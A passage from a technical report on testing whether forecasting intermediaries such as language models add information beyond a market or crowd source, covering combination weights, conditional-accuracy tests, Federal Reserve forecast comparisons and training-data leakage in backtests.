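Some benchmark designers may hope to avoid regressions by reporting each product's edge over the source. On each question, the edge is the source's score minus the product's. Suppose all products answer the same questions. Averaging over the questions gives

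average edge = source's average score − product's average score

The first term is the same for every product, so ranking by edge gives the same order as ranking by Brier score. This holds for any source and any scoring rule. Dividing by the source's average score to get a skill score doesn't change the order either. In the running example, the edge over the market is 0.09 for the recalibrated B, 0 for A and −0.08 for the raw B, which is also their order by Brier score.

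The edge shows whether a product beats the source, which a list of Brier scores without the source would not. But ranking by edge doesn't reward a product for having information the source lacks. A, which copies the price, ranks above B, although only B has a positive combination value. In the first ForecastBench round, 14 of the 15 configurations with the best edge had the market price in their prompts.

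Subtracting the market's score can change the products' order if they answer different questions. Suppose one product answers only questions priced at 0.5, where the market's Brier score is 0.25, and scores 0.24. Another answers only questions on which the market scores 0.0475, and scores 0.05. The second product has the better Brier score, but the first has the better edge. Here the subtraction roughly adjusts for difficulty. A fuller adjustment estimates an effect for each product and an effect for each question. The source's score depends only on the question, so the question effects absorb it, and the adjusted rankings are the same whether or not it is subtracted. Vaticinus Research confirmed this on a group of human forecasters who had answered different questions.

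The combination value and the log-likelihood gain avoid the problem because they depend on how the product's forecasts relate, question by question, to the source's errors, a relationship that subtracting averages cannot recover.

### Why estimated weights often lose to a simple average

Even after a test has shown that an intermediary adds information, estimating the best weight from past questions and using it on new ones often gives worse forecasts than weighting everything equally. Wang and colleagues cite decades of such results. In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly series. Economists call this pattern the forecast combination puzzle, because with enough data the estimated weights should give better forecasts.

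Estimation error explains much of this. An equal average of the market and B has a Brier score of 0.20, only 0.008 worse than with the best weight of 0.3. An error in the weight raises the expected Brier score by the square of the error times E[d²], which is 0.2 in this example. The standard error of a weight estimated from T questions is about 1.1/√T. At T = 30 it is 0.2, the same as the distance between 0.3 and 0.5. So with fewer than about 30 past questions, an analyst who estimates the weight will on average do worse than one who uses equal weights.

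But averaging the two forecasts equally beats using the source alone only if the intermediary is good enough that w* is more than one quarter. If the source encompasses the intermediary, averaging raises the mean squared error by E[d²]/4. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, derive the same penalty for averaging a correct model with one that always forecasts the mean. They argue that simple averages look robust partly because researchers usually screen out bad forecasts before combining the rest, and partly because studies tend not to emphasise cases where the average does badly.

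Qian and colleagues also distinguish two situations that call for different methods. In the first, one forecast is already about as good as any combination, so the sensible goal is to find it. In the second, the forecasts contain different information, and a combination can beat all of them. Finding the best of K forecasts adds relatively little estimation error, which grows with the logarithm of K. Finding the best weights adds much more, and this error grows almost in proportion to K when there is plenty of data. Their method includes the simple average as a candidate, so it can fall back on the average when estimating weights would add more error than it removes.

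Weights can also go out of date. Fair and Shiller warned that forecasters learn from their errors, re-estimate their models, and may already have combined the forecasts themselves. Similarly, a weight estimated on last year's version of an AI product may be wrong for the current one.

Another common approach is to weight each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error and ignore the correlation between the forecasts' errors. Wang and colleagues report that this often works better than estimating the correlation. This method gives B a weight of 0.42 against the market, and the combined forecast has a Brier score of 0.195, which is better than the simple average. But it would also give A a weight of 0.5, because A copies the market price and is therefore equally accurate. These weights may be useful for making forecasts, but they can't show whether an intermediary adds information.

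Even a reliable finding that an intermediary adds information doesn't guarantee that using it will improve forecasts. Clark and McCracken (2012), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, study cases in which the extra variables in the larger model have small but nonzero effects. With limited data, the error from estimating those effects can cancel the benefit of including the variables. A buyer with only a few dozen resolved questions may therefore be right to ignore an intermediary that does add information to the source.

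## Where and when an intermediary helps

An intermediary can match its source on average because it helps on some questions and hurts on others. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that language models' forecasting ability varies sharply with the kind of question and the framing of the prompt, so this mixture is likely when the intermediary is a language model.

Suppose a market prices 200 questions at 0.5, half of them about interest rates and half about court rulings. On each question, an intermediary picks one answer and gives it a probability of 0.7. It picks correctly on 70% of the interest-rate questions but only 50% of the court questions. The market's Brier score is 0.25 on both topics. The intermediary's is 0.21 on the interest-rate questions and 0.29 on the court questions, for an average of 0.25. A test of equal accuracy on all 200 questions would show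 no difference, but a user who followed the intermediary on interest rates and the market on court rulings would score 0.23.

### Regressing the difference in loss

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, devised a test for such patterns, which the journal Econometrica published in 2006. For each question, let ΔL be the source's loss minus the intermediary's, so that it is positive when the intermediary did better. The hypothesis is that nothing known at forecast time helps to predict this difference:

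E[ΔL | information at forecast time] = 0

Nobody can check every piece of information, so the analyst picks a few facts, such as the topic, the forecast horizon or the size of the market, and regresses ΔL on a constant and those facts. The test statistic is nR². Here n is the number of questions, and R² is the sum of the squared fitted values divided by the sum of the squared ΔLs. If the hypothesis is true, nR² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each coefficient, including the constant.

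In the example, ΔL is 0.16 when the intermediary picks correctly and −0.24 when it doesn't. The regression on a constant and the topic predicts 0.04 for interest rates and −0.04 for rulings. The squared predictions add up to 200 × 0.04² = 0.32 and the squared ΔLs to 7.68. R² is therefore 0.042 and the statistic is 8.3. The 5% threshold with two coefficients is 5.99, so the test rejects the hypothesis. With 100 questions in the same proportions, the statistic would be 4.2, below the threshold, and the analyst would miss the pattern.

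This short version assumes that ΔL has the same variance in all circumstances. The general version multiplies ΔL by the constant and by each fact to form a vector Z, then computes nZ̄′Ω⁻¹Z̄, which equals 8.4 in the example. Here Z̄ is the average of Z and Ω is the average of ZZ′. Forecasts made several periods ahead need a correction for overlap, as in the encompassing test.

The test's result depends on which facts the analyst chooses. Giacomini and White warn that the test can miss a real pattern if the analyst leaves out the fact that drives it, and that irrelevant facts weaken the test. The analyst also needs to choose the facts before looking at the results, because someone who tries 20 irrelevant facts one at a time should expect about one of them to pass a 5% test.

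If the test rejects the hypothesis, the fitted regression gives a rule for choosing a forecast. The user enters the facts about a new question into the regression and picks the intermediary if the predicted ΔL is above a threshold, and the source if it is below. The threshold could be zero, or higher if the intermediary costs money to run. Giacomini and White also suggest counting how often the rule would have picked each forecast in the past. In the example, it would have picked each forecast half the time.

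Their test evaluates a whole forecasting method, including how the forecaster estimates the model and how much past data the estimates use. A good model can forecast badly if its parameters are imprecisely estimated. For an AI product, this would mean testing what customers receive, with its actual prompts and update schedule. The theory requires each forecast to depend on a limited stretch of past data, so it does not cover a method that keeps adding data without discarding any.

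### Choosing a forecast or weighting it

Giacomini and White's test compares the accuracy of two forecasts. An encompassing test can also take circumstances into account by letting the weight on the intermediary vary. The simplest way is to estimate a separate weight for each topic. In the example, the best weight is 1 on interest rates and 0 on rulings, so both approaches lead to the same advice.

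But suppose the intermediary picks correctly on 60% of the questions in both topics. Its Brier score is then 0.25 on each, the same as the market's. Giacomini and White's hypothesis is true, and their rule gives no basis for choosing between the forecasts. The best weight on the intermediary is still one half in both topics. The combined forecast gives 0.6 to the intermediary's pick and scores 0.24, so the intermediary adds information in both topics even though it is only as accurate as the market.

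The opposite can also happen. Suppose the intermediary picks outcomes at random on both topics, but gives its pick a probability of 0.6 on interest rates and 0.9 on rulings. Its Brier score is 0.01 worse than the market's on interest rates and 0.16 worse on rulings. With enough questions the test will detect this difference, but the best weight is zero on both topics, because random picks contain no information. The test of conditional accuracy therefore suits a user who must choose one forecast. Someone who can combine them, or who wants to know whether the intermediary adds information, needs the varying weights.

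### Can two forecasts be equally accurate in all circumstances?

Economists have argued about whether Giacomini and White's hypothesis can ever be true. Their own paper proves that, under squared error, two different forecasts have equal expected loss given everything known only if the expected outcome is exactly halfway between them. This is because two forecasts are equally accurate only when the best weighted average of them gives each a weight of one half, and that has to hold however much one knows about a question. The intermediary that is right 60% of the time meets this condition, since 0.6 is halfway between the market's 0.5 and its own 0.7.

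In *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, Zhu and Timmermann (2020) first concluded that the answer is no when forecasters estimate their models from a rolling window of recent data. Equal conditional expected accuracy would require the outcome to depend on the forecasters' past estimation errors, and there is usually no reason why it should. In a 2022 revision, they softened the claim to say that equal accuracy fails in many situations, and added examples where it holds. In one example, the outcome is the average of two moving averages plus noise, and each forecaster uses only one of the moving averages.

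McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructs cases where the hypothesis holds even with an estimated parameter, but considers them strange and very unlikely to occur in economic data. McCracken also imagines three banks that forecast inflation. If the first bank's forecasts have the same conditional accuracy as those of each of the other two, the other two must always give identical forecasts. Similarly, a market price could not have exactly the same conditional accuracy as two AI forecasters whose forecasts differ.

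Much of this criticism applies only if the test conditions on everything known, including the forecasts themselves. Giacomini and White also allow the test to condition on fewer facts. If it conditions only on the topic, the hypothesis is that average loss is equal within each topic, which is much less peculiar. Exact equality is still unlikely, so if the test doesn't reject it, the reason may only be that there were too few questions. In one set of McCracken's simulations, the test usually rejected a false hypothesis well under 25% of the time with 175 or fewer forecasts. With 1,000 forecasts, it did so about 10% to 80% of the time. An estimate of the difference in each circumstance, with its confidence interval, is therefore more useful than the test result alone.

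Zhu and Timmermann propose a test that can be more powerful than Giacomini and White's. It checks whether anything known in advance predicts the error of the simple average of two forecasts. They applied both tests to two forecasts of US inflation, one based on a constant average and the other on the previous four months' inflation. The information known in advance was the previous error of the two forecasts' average. Giacomini and White's statistic was 1.45, below the 5% threshold of 1.96, and Zhu and Timmermann's was 4.56. For economic growth, the statistics were 0.24 and 2.27, respectively.

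But the two tests are equivalent only if the known facts include the gap between the forecasts. In the example with interest rates and rulings, suppose the intermediary picks "yes" half the time. On interest rates, the simple average is too low when the pick is "yes" and too high when it is "no". On rulings, the errors are reversed. The errors cancel within each topic, so a version of the new test that used only the topic would not detect them.

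### Four language models and nine sources

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) is the largest application of varying weights to language models. Tiwari and colleagues collected 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions from nine sources. Two are prediction markets, Polymarket and Manifold, and two are sets of crowd forecasts, from the forecasting platform INFER and ForecastBench's public data. The other five provide data such as economic statistics, conflict counts and share prices. For these, the researchers made the reference forecasts themselves by averaging standard statistical models.

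The four language models were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI and two Llama models from Meta, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each received the question, its resolution rules and the forecast date, but not the source's forecast. They had no search tool or retrieved documents, so any information they added came from their training.

For each source, Tiwari and colleagues define replacement advantage as the gain in Brier score from replacing the source with the model, and combination value as the gain from combining the two. The weight on the model in the combination can be negative or greater than one. Combination value cannot be negative, because a weight of zero leaves the source's forecast unchanged.

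They also derive how much separate weights can gain over a single weight for all sources. Let πₖ be source k's share of the questions, Aₖ the average squared disagreement between model and source, λₖ the best weight for that source and λ_G the best single weight. The gain is

Σ πₖAₖ(λₖ − λ_G)²

In the example with two topics, A is 0.04 on both, the best separate weights are 1 and 0, and the best single weight is 0.5. Using separate weights lowers the Brier score by 0.04 × 0.5² = 0.01, from 0.24 to 0.23. Separate weights help little if the best weights are similar or the forecasts rarely differ.

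The formula assumes that the best weights are known. In practice, an estimate based on a few questions can easily be worse than a single weight for everything. Their method therefore works in three steps:

1. Using only questions that have already resolved, it fits one set of weights for all sources together and another set for each source. Each set covers the source and the four models and adds up to one.
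2. It averages the two sets, giving the source's own set a share of n/(n + 50), where n is the source's number of resolved questions. This is called shrinkage. The share is 17% with 10 questions, 50% with 50 and 97% with 1,900.
3. It combines the forecasts, moves any result below 0 or above 1 back into range, and recalibrates using its own earlier predictions.

Until 150 questions have resolved, the method just returns the source's forecast.

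### Worse alone, useful in combination

Tiwari and colleagues compared the result with a recalibrated version of the source, so that corrections that need no model would not count as the models' contribution. The recalibrated source had a Brier score of 0.0757. The best model alone scored 0.0946, or 24.94% worse, and the best pool of the four models without the source scored 0.0873. But combining the source and the models gave a score of 0.0732, a 3.35% improvement over the recalibrated source (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

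The combination and the source were recalibrated in different ways. When both were recalibrated the same way, the source scored 0.0756 and the improvement was still about 3.1%. A single set of weights for all nine sources accounted for 0.00145 of the total gain of 0.00254, and separate weights added the other 0.00109. The interval for the gain from separate weights runs from 0.00033 to 0.00186, so that gain could be below 0.001, which Tiwari and colleagues had set as the smallest gain of practical interest. More flexible methods, which could also vary the weights from question to question, did not do significantly better.

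The gain varied widely from source to source:

| Source | Questions | Recalibrated source | Combination | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.0004 (−0.0001 to 0.0009) |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 0.0037 (0.0024 to 0.0051) |
| ForecastBench crowd | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | 0.0031 (0.0018 to 0.0044) |
| INFER | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 0.0048 (0.0028 to 0.0067) |
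| FRED (US economic data) | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | 0.0079 (0.0031 to 0.0127) |
| Yahoo Finance | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.2415 | 0.0003 (−0.0002 to 0.0009) |
| DBnomics (weather) | 78 | 0.1501 | 0.1500 | 0.0001 (−0.0005 to 0.0008) |
| ACLED (armed conflict) | 72 | 0.1549 | 0.1491 | 0.0059 (−0.0006 to 0.0124) |
| Wikipedia | 61 | 0.1409 | 0.1365 | 0.0044 (−0.0011 to 0.0099) |

Polymarket provided 38% of the questions but only about 6% of the total gain. The average improvement of 3.35% overstates the improvement on Polymarket's prices, which was about 0.6% and could be zero. The improvement for INFER was 6.7%. The results for ACLED and Wikipedia are too imprecise to show whether there was a gain, since their intervals include both zero and gains larger than INFER's. For weather and share prices, the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a gain of even 0.001.

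### Participation, confidence and seeing the source

Larger markets and crowds may leave less for a model to add. To check this, Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 4,454 market and crowd questions within each source by trading volume or number of participants, then divided them into four equal groups. The average total weight on the models fell from 0.202 in the group with the lowest participation to 0.149, 0.083 and then 0.029 as participation rose. The decline remained after they controlled for the source, the forecast horizon and how extreme the source's probability was.

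This is weaker evidence than it looks. The method fits its weights by source, not by participation, so two questions from the same source can differ in weight only if their dates differ. Each source's questions are spread evenly over the four groups. The fall in the average weight must therefore come from differences in when the questions were asked, which the controls did not cover.

In a separate, more direct check, Tiwari and colleagues fitted one weight for each participation group on the earliest 80% of the questions and tested it on the latest 20%. The gain fell from 0.0020 in the group with the lowest participation to 0.0001 in the group with the highest, where the interval includes zero. This suggests that the models help most where few people have taken part. However, the check used the sources' raw forecasts, so some of the gain in markets with few participants may come from correcting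 poor calibration.

A model's own confidence was a poor guide to when it would help. Tiwari and colleagues measured how well confidence separated the questions on which a model beat the source from those on which it didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.50 for the four models, while a predictor fitted to past results scored 0.68. A user deciding when to rely on a model would do better to keep a record of its past forecasts than to go by its confidence.

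Showing the models the source's forecast made their own forecasts more accurate but less useful in combination with the source's. Their standalone Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, while their combination value fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The correlation between their forecasts and the source's rose from 0.60 to 0.84. The models probably moved toward the number they were shown, although the experiment doesn't establish that copying caused the whole loss.

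### A later test and older models

Tiwari and colleagues set aside 1,173 questions from February 26, 2026 onward for a final test. The combination improved on the source by 0.0023, close to the 0.0025 in the main results, but the 95% interval runs from −0.0004 to 0.0049. Several questions can concern the same event, so the number of separate events matters more than the number of questions. Tiwari and colleagues estimate that a reliable test would need about 1,800 events, and this one had 947. The result is consistent with the earlier gain but does not confirm it.

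The models also made their forecasts after the questions had resolved. Tiwari and colleagues required each model's stated knowledge cutoff to be at least 31 days before the forecast date, but some later information may still have reached the training data, which would exaggerate the gains. The gain was smallest on the questions with the highest participation, which is somewhat reassuring because leaked information would probably be most plentiful for widely followed events.

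The four models date from 2024 and 2025, have cutoffs no later than June 2024, and could not look anything up. The weights and the 3.35% are therefore weak evidence of how much a current system with a search tool would add. Such a system could add more because it knows more, or less because it reads the same news as the traders. Newer systems haven't clearly overtaken market prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that, as of August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench had beaten the price they were given, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. However, that result concerns replacement advantage, which the four older models also lacked overall.

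## Testing an intermediary that has already seen the source

Most products read their source before they answer, so their output tracks it closely. This makes the weights in an encompassing regression hard to estimate and interpret. Tiwari and colleagues found that showing models the source's forecast halved their combination value, but a drop in the models' regression weight alone would not have been enough to show this loss.

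### The same evidence with different weights

Suppose a well-calibrated market prices 200 questions at 0.3 and another 200 at 0.7, and an intermediary has evidence that the market lacks. At each price, the evidence is favourable on half of the questions. Those events happen 10 percentage points more often than the price implies, and the rest happen 10 points less often. The true frequencies are therefore 0.4 and 0.2 for the questions priced at 0.3, and 0.8 and 0.6 for those priced at 0.7.

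Without seeing the price, the intermediary gives 0.6 when its evidence is favourable and 0.4 when it isn't. After seeing the price, it might move 10 points up or down from that price, which is the correct amount, or it might move too little (2 points) or too much (20 points). The table gives the weights from the unrestricted regression, y = α + βg + γf, where g is the price and f is the intermediary's forecast. The standard errors expected with 400 questions are in brackets.

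| Intermediary's forecast | Correlation with price | Weight on price | Weight on intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or 0.4, price unseen | 0 | 1 (0.11) | 1 (0.22) |
| Price ± 0.10 | 0.89 | 0 (0.25) | 1 (0.22) |
| Price ± 0.02 | 0.995 | −4 (1.12) | 5 (1.12) |
| Price ± 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.5 (0.16) | 0.5 (0.11) |

All four versions add the same information, 0.024 nats, because anyone who has the price and the forecast can work out whether the evidence was favourable. In every row, the best combination lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20, and the intermediary's weight is 4.5 standard errors from zero. But if the intermediary sees the price and overreacts, its weight falls from 1 to 0.5, and an analyst might conclude that it had started copying. Vaticinus Research found a similar pattern in paired runs on ForecastBench, where showing models the price lowered their weight but not their log-likelihood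 gain.

The timid version has the least stable weights. The 95% interval for its weight runs from 2.8 to 7.2, and a new sample could easily give weights of 4 and −3 instead of 5 and −4. The regression estimates the sum of the two weights much more precisely, with a standard error of 0.11. A timid product can also lose information if it rounds its answers, since 0.32 and 0.28 both become 0.30 when rounded to the nearest 5 percentage points.

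### Testing the revision

A more readable test asks whether the intermediary's departure from the source predicts the source's error:

y − g = a + θ(f − g) + error

A slope θ of zero means the departures contain no usable information, and a slope of one means a user should accept them in full. In the example, θ is 1 for the version that moves 10 points, 5 for the one that underreacts and 0.5 for the one that overreacts. A user should multiply each version's departures by its slope.

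This is the sum-to-one regression rearranged, so a miscalibrated source can still mislead it. An intermediary that only recalibrated the overconfident source from the earlier example, changing 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.3, would get a slope of 1. The remedy is to include the source's forecast in the regression:

y − g = a + bg + θ(f − g) + error

The pure recalibrator's departures are now an exact function of g, so the regression can't estimate a separate slope for them. For other intermediaries, θ equals γ from the unrestricted regression and has the same standard error, so rearranging the regression doesn't make the test more powerful. It helps because b then describes the source's calibration, θ describes the departures, and the two estimates no longer offset each other. With probabilities, an analyst can rearrange the regression the same way in log-odds, and rearranging doesn't change the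 log-likelihood gain.

A stricter test is also possible when the intermediary has seen the source. If it has used the source well, the source should add no useful information beyond the intermediary's, so the source's weight should be 0 and the intermediary's should be 1. Only the version that moves 10 points has these weights.

### US policymakers and their staff

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, is a human intermediary of this kind. Before each meeting, its members received the Greenbook, a forecast by the Federal Reserve's staff. Twice a year, the committee published its own forecasts of inflation, unemployment and economic growth. Members could revise their forecasts for about a week after the meeting, so they had roughly two weeks' more data than the staff.

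*The FOMC versus the Staff* (Romer and Romer, 2007) regressed the outcomes from 1979 to 2001 on both forecasts, using the midpoint of the members' range as the committee's forecast. Each pair in the table gives the staff's weight, then the committee's.

| Outcome | Whole period | July 1979 to July 1990 | February 1991 to July 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.10, −0.10 | 1.54, −0.54 | 0.84, −0.22 |
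| Unemployment | 0.97, −0.03 | 1.59, −0.66 | 0.51, 0.35 |
| Growth | 0.25, 0.63 | 0.86, −0.03 | −0.81, 1.74 |

The inflation weights sum to one, so the revision test gives the same result. When the committee forecast inflation one point higher than the staff did, actual inflation tended to be 0.1 points lower. Romer and Romer conclude that anyone who had both the staff's and the committee's forecasts of inflation and unemployment could have ignored the committee's.

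The sample has fewer than 70 forecasts of each variable, and the 95% interval for the committee's inflation weight runs from about −0.8 to 0.6. The committee may therefore have had a little information about inflation that the staff lacked. But the interval excludes 1, the weight the committee's forecast would have had if members had made good use of the staff forecast. The test also uses only the midpoint of the members' forecasts, so some members may have had information that the midpoint does not reflect.

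For growth over the whole period, neither weight differs significantly from zero. Romer and Romer attribute this largely to collinearity, because the committee's growth forecasts stayed close to the staff's. In the later half of the period, the committee's weight of 1.74 is significant, and the pair of weights resembles the timid intermediary's. Members apparently moved away from the staff's forecasts in the right direction but not far enough. However, leaving out a single forecast, the one made in July 1981 for the following year, shifts the whole-period growth results strongly in the committee's favour.

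The committee seems to have acted on its departures from the staff forecasts. Romer and Romer compared the interest-rate changes that the staff forecasts could not explain with the gaps between the two forecasts. When the committee's inflation forecast was a point above the staff's, it set rates about 0.3 points higher than usual. When its unemployment forecast was a point higher, it set them 0.5 points lower. These estimates are marginally significant, and the gaps for all three variables together explain 17% of the variation. Transcripts support the link for meetings in 1979 and 1991, when members argued for a policy by saying the staff forecast was wrong. At a third meeting, in 1982, they paid little attention to the difference.

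### The Federal Reserve and outside forecasters

The staff did far better in a comparison with commercial forecasters. In *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (1996; revised version published in 2000), Romer and Romer used the revision test itself, regressing the commercial forecasters' errors on the gap between the staff's forecast and the commercial one. For inflation beyond the current quarter, the slope was typically between 1 and 1.5 and almost always significant at the 1% level. When the two forecasts differed, inflation typically departed from the commercial forecast in the direction the staff predicted, and by at least as much.

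The commercial forecasters had not seen the staff forecast, which the Federal Reserve kept secret for five years, but they did see the Fed's interest-rate decisions. After a one-point rise in the target rate, they raised their own inflation forecasts by 0.1 to 0.2 points. An AI system can similarly pick up information from a source it never reads, for example through news articles that mention the market's odds.

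The staff's advantage later shrank. D'Agostino and Whelan (2007), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, found that the staff's inflation forecasts three and four quarters ahead were highly significant up to 1991 but not from 1992 to 2001. The staff kept its lead only over very short horizons. One explanation is that the staff knew more than outsiders about future interest rates until 1994, when the Federal Reserve started to become more open about its plans.

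*Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage* (Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang, 2023) examined this explanation. For inflation two quarters ahead, the staff's weight fell from 1.11 before 1994 to 0.22 afterwards. They concluded that the staff forecast no longer encompassed the private one. But their test also requires the staff's weight to be 1, and the private forecast's weight was 0.10, which is not significant. The result therefore reflects the decline of the staff forecast more than any information in the private one.

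They also compared periods when only the Federal Reserve had anticipated the path of interest rates with periods when it and the market were equally well informed. From two quarters ahead, the test rejected encompassing only in the second group. This difference may come from sample size, because the first group had only 62 observations against 140 in the second, and the staff's weight two quarters ahead was nearly the same in both, at 0.70 and 0.65. In a separate calculation, Guisinger and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the gap in squared error to knowledge of future policy. An AI vendor with a private data feed could have the same kind of advantage until the data became public.

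### Showing the price or withholding it

Nobody can know what the committee would have forecast without the Greenbook. With software, researchers can run the same system with and without its source. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, did this with a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, in which language models search the news repeatedly before forecasting. They varied search and the market price separately on 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets. These are the Brier scores:

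| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Price withheld | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Price shown | 0.103 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. The model without search did worse, even when it was given the price. An earlier model, the best overall in ForecastBench's original comparison, also did worse, scoring 0.109 with the price in its prompt. Both models would have scored better by repeating the price, although their departures from it could still have contained some information.

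Search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it, so nearly all of its benefit remained when the price was shown. Alur and colleagues argue that access to the price greatly reduces the effect of search, because showing the price closes about 42% of the gap between the versions with and without search. But that percentage measures how well the price substitutes for search, not how much search adds once the price is known. Either the searches found information that the price didn't reflect, or some of the search results leaked the outcomes.

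The system with both inputs beat the price by 0.021, but 76 questions are too few to give confidence in a gap of that size. A panel of expert human forecasters scored 0.074 on the same questions. The gap between the panel and the price was nearly the same size, and its p-value was 0.07.

Seeing the price improved the score of the system with search by 0.010, slightly less than the 0.013 improvement without search. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) reports a larger difference of the same kind in forecasts for US companies. Current market data reduced the squared error of a simple statistical model by 0.60% and that of a richer model by 0.14%. The effect of seeing the source therefore depends on what else an intermediary can learn, so a result for one version of a product may not hold for the next.

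How an agent keeps track of its evidence can also affect its accuracy. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gave search agents the crowd's forecast on 200 market questions and scored them on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. The crowd scored 81.5. A plain agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9, so it worsened the forecasts it was given. When the agent had to update a written summary of its evidence and its probability at every step, its score rose to 84.2. The same change didn't help an agent built on GPT-5.4. Murphy's full system beat the crowd by 2.3 points, but the difference was not significant and came entirely from one of the two batches of 100 questions.

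### Asking a model to update the price

Instructions can change how a model uses a market price. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, studied 856 contracts on whether a company would mention a particular word in its next earnings call. GPT-5.1 read the previous call's transcript and recent news. Without the price, its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1991. Adding the price to the prompt as one more fact improved the score to 0.1674, and telling the model to start from the price and revise it improved the score to 0.1470. The market price alone scored 0.1402, and a blend of 70% market price and 30% revised forecast scored 0.1392.

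The Brier score of a blend is a quadratic function of the weight, so the last three scores determine its minimum. The best weight on the model is about 0.27, which is also the slope in the revision test without a constant. The model's departures from the market, typically about 12 points, were nearly four times too large. The best blend improves on the market by only 0.0010, and Kim and colleagues achieved almost all of that gain with their weight of 0.3.

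That gain has a standard error of about 0.0009 if the size of the departures is unrelated to the size of the market's errors and the contracts are independent. On the same assumptions, the revision test has a statistic of about 2.5, which would be significant. The revision test is more sensitive because it depends only on whether the departures point in the right direction, whereas the noise they add also reduces the blend's gain. But the 856 contracts come from only 70 earnings calls, and words in the same call are unlikely to be independent, so even the revision result is uncertain.

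Kim and colleagues suggest that the model helps most when the market is unsure. When the model and market fell on opposite sides of 0.5, the model was closer to the outcome in 22 of 38 contracts priced between 0.5 and 0.7, a result that chance could easily produce. Outside this range, the market was closer in 26 of 32.

Other blends have not helped at all. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, averaged the forecasts of four models and blended that average with the market price. At the last recorded state of each question, the market scored 0.176 (lower is better), a blend with 20% weight on the models scored 0.179, and an equal blend scored 0.189. A parabola through these scores is lowest at a slightly negative weight on the models, so moving the price toward their average forecast would not have improved it.

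### Forecasts before and after exposure

A single forecast from a system that has seen the source cannot reveal whether it had information and lost it. A better evaluation records a blind forecast, made before the system sees the source, and a final forecast made afterwards. It could work as follows:

1. Fix the reference forecast and its time. Block the system's access to the source, including websites that repeat it, and record the blind forecast.
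2. For each question, decide at random whether to show the source. Then ask for a final forecast either way, because a second attempt may differ from the first even without new information.
3. Record the final forecast and the reason for any departure from the source.
4. Once the questions resolve, test the blind forecasts with the unrestricted regression. Apply the revision test, with the source's forecast included, to the final forecasts of the group that saw the source.
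5. In that same group, add the blind forecast to the revision regression. If it still helps to predict the outcome, the system discarded information after seeing the source.

If only the blind forecasts add information, the user should keep the source away from the system and combine the two forecasts outside it. If only the final forecasts do, the source may have helped the system find an error. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a market on January rainfall in Dallas that gave a higher probability to rainfall above 3 than to rainfall above 2. A model identified this as impossible, which it could not have done without seeing the prices. In another case in the study, a model departed from the price because of same-day news about the quarterback Kirk Cousins, which it could have found without seeing the price. Both are selected successes, so they show why a model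 might depart from the price but not how often departures are right.

The evaluation should also skip the blind forecast on some randomly chosen questions, in case committing to a number makes the system reluctant to change it. It should average several runs of each forecast, because random variation lowers the slope in the revision test. If a system's departures combine a correct move of 10 points with random variation that has a standard deviation of 10 points, the slope is 0.5 for a single run but 0.91 for the average of ten, although the evidence behind both is the same.

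The number of questions required depends mostly on how much the intermediary can improve on the source. For an 80% chance of detecting added information at the 5% level, the number is roughly 7.85 times the Brier score of the best combination, divided by the improvement over the source. The example at the start of this section requires about 160 questions in the group that sees the source. Detecting an improvement as small as the one from the earnings-call contracts would require nearly 1,100 independent questions.

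## Errors that make an intermediary seem to add information

The tests described so far count an intermediary as adding information whenever its output predicts the outcome better than the source alone does. A product passes easily if it already had access to the outcome, and it may also pass easily if its output is compared with yesterday's price instead of the current one. Most of these errors exaggerate what the product adds, so its vendor has little reason to look for them.

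### Outcomes in the training data

Leakage occurs when a system that should be forecasting from an earlier date has information about the outcome or other later events. It is a risk in backtests, where researchers ask a system about questions that have already resolved. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaks through the material a system reads from leaks through its training data.

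Even a small leak of the outcome can make a forecast look much more accurate. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) model a leak as moving the leak-free forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the original, so the squared error falls by a fraction w(2 − w). Moving the forecast halfway gives 75% of the benefit of knowing the outcome.

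Recalled outcomes can distort tests of added information even more than they distort accuracy. Suppose intermediary A, which copies the market's 0.7, recalls the outcome of one question in 20 and gives 1 or 0 on those. Its Brier score improves only from 0.21 to 0.20, but its apparent added information is 0.05 × 0.611 = 0.031 nats. That is more than the 0.024 nats that an honest intermediary added in the previous section by adjusting every price by 10 points.

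Zhang and Stadie also planted leaks. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, including news-style documents about forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One such document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the clean copy's, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.128 on the fifth of questions where the clean copy had done worst and 0.010 on the fifth where it had done best. Leakage helps most on surprising outcomes, which the source is also likely to get wrong.

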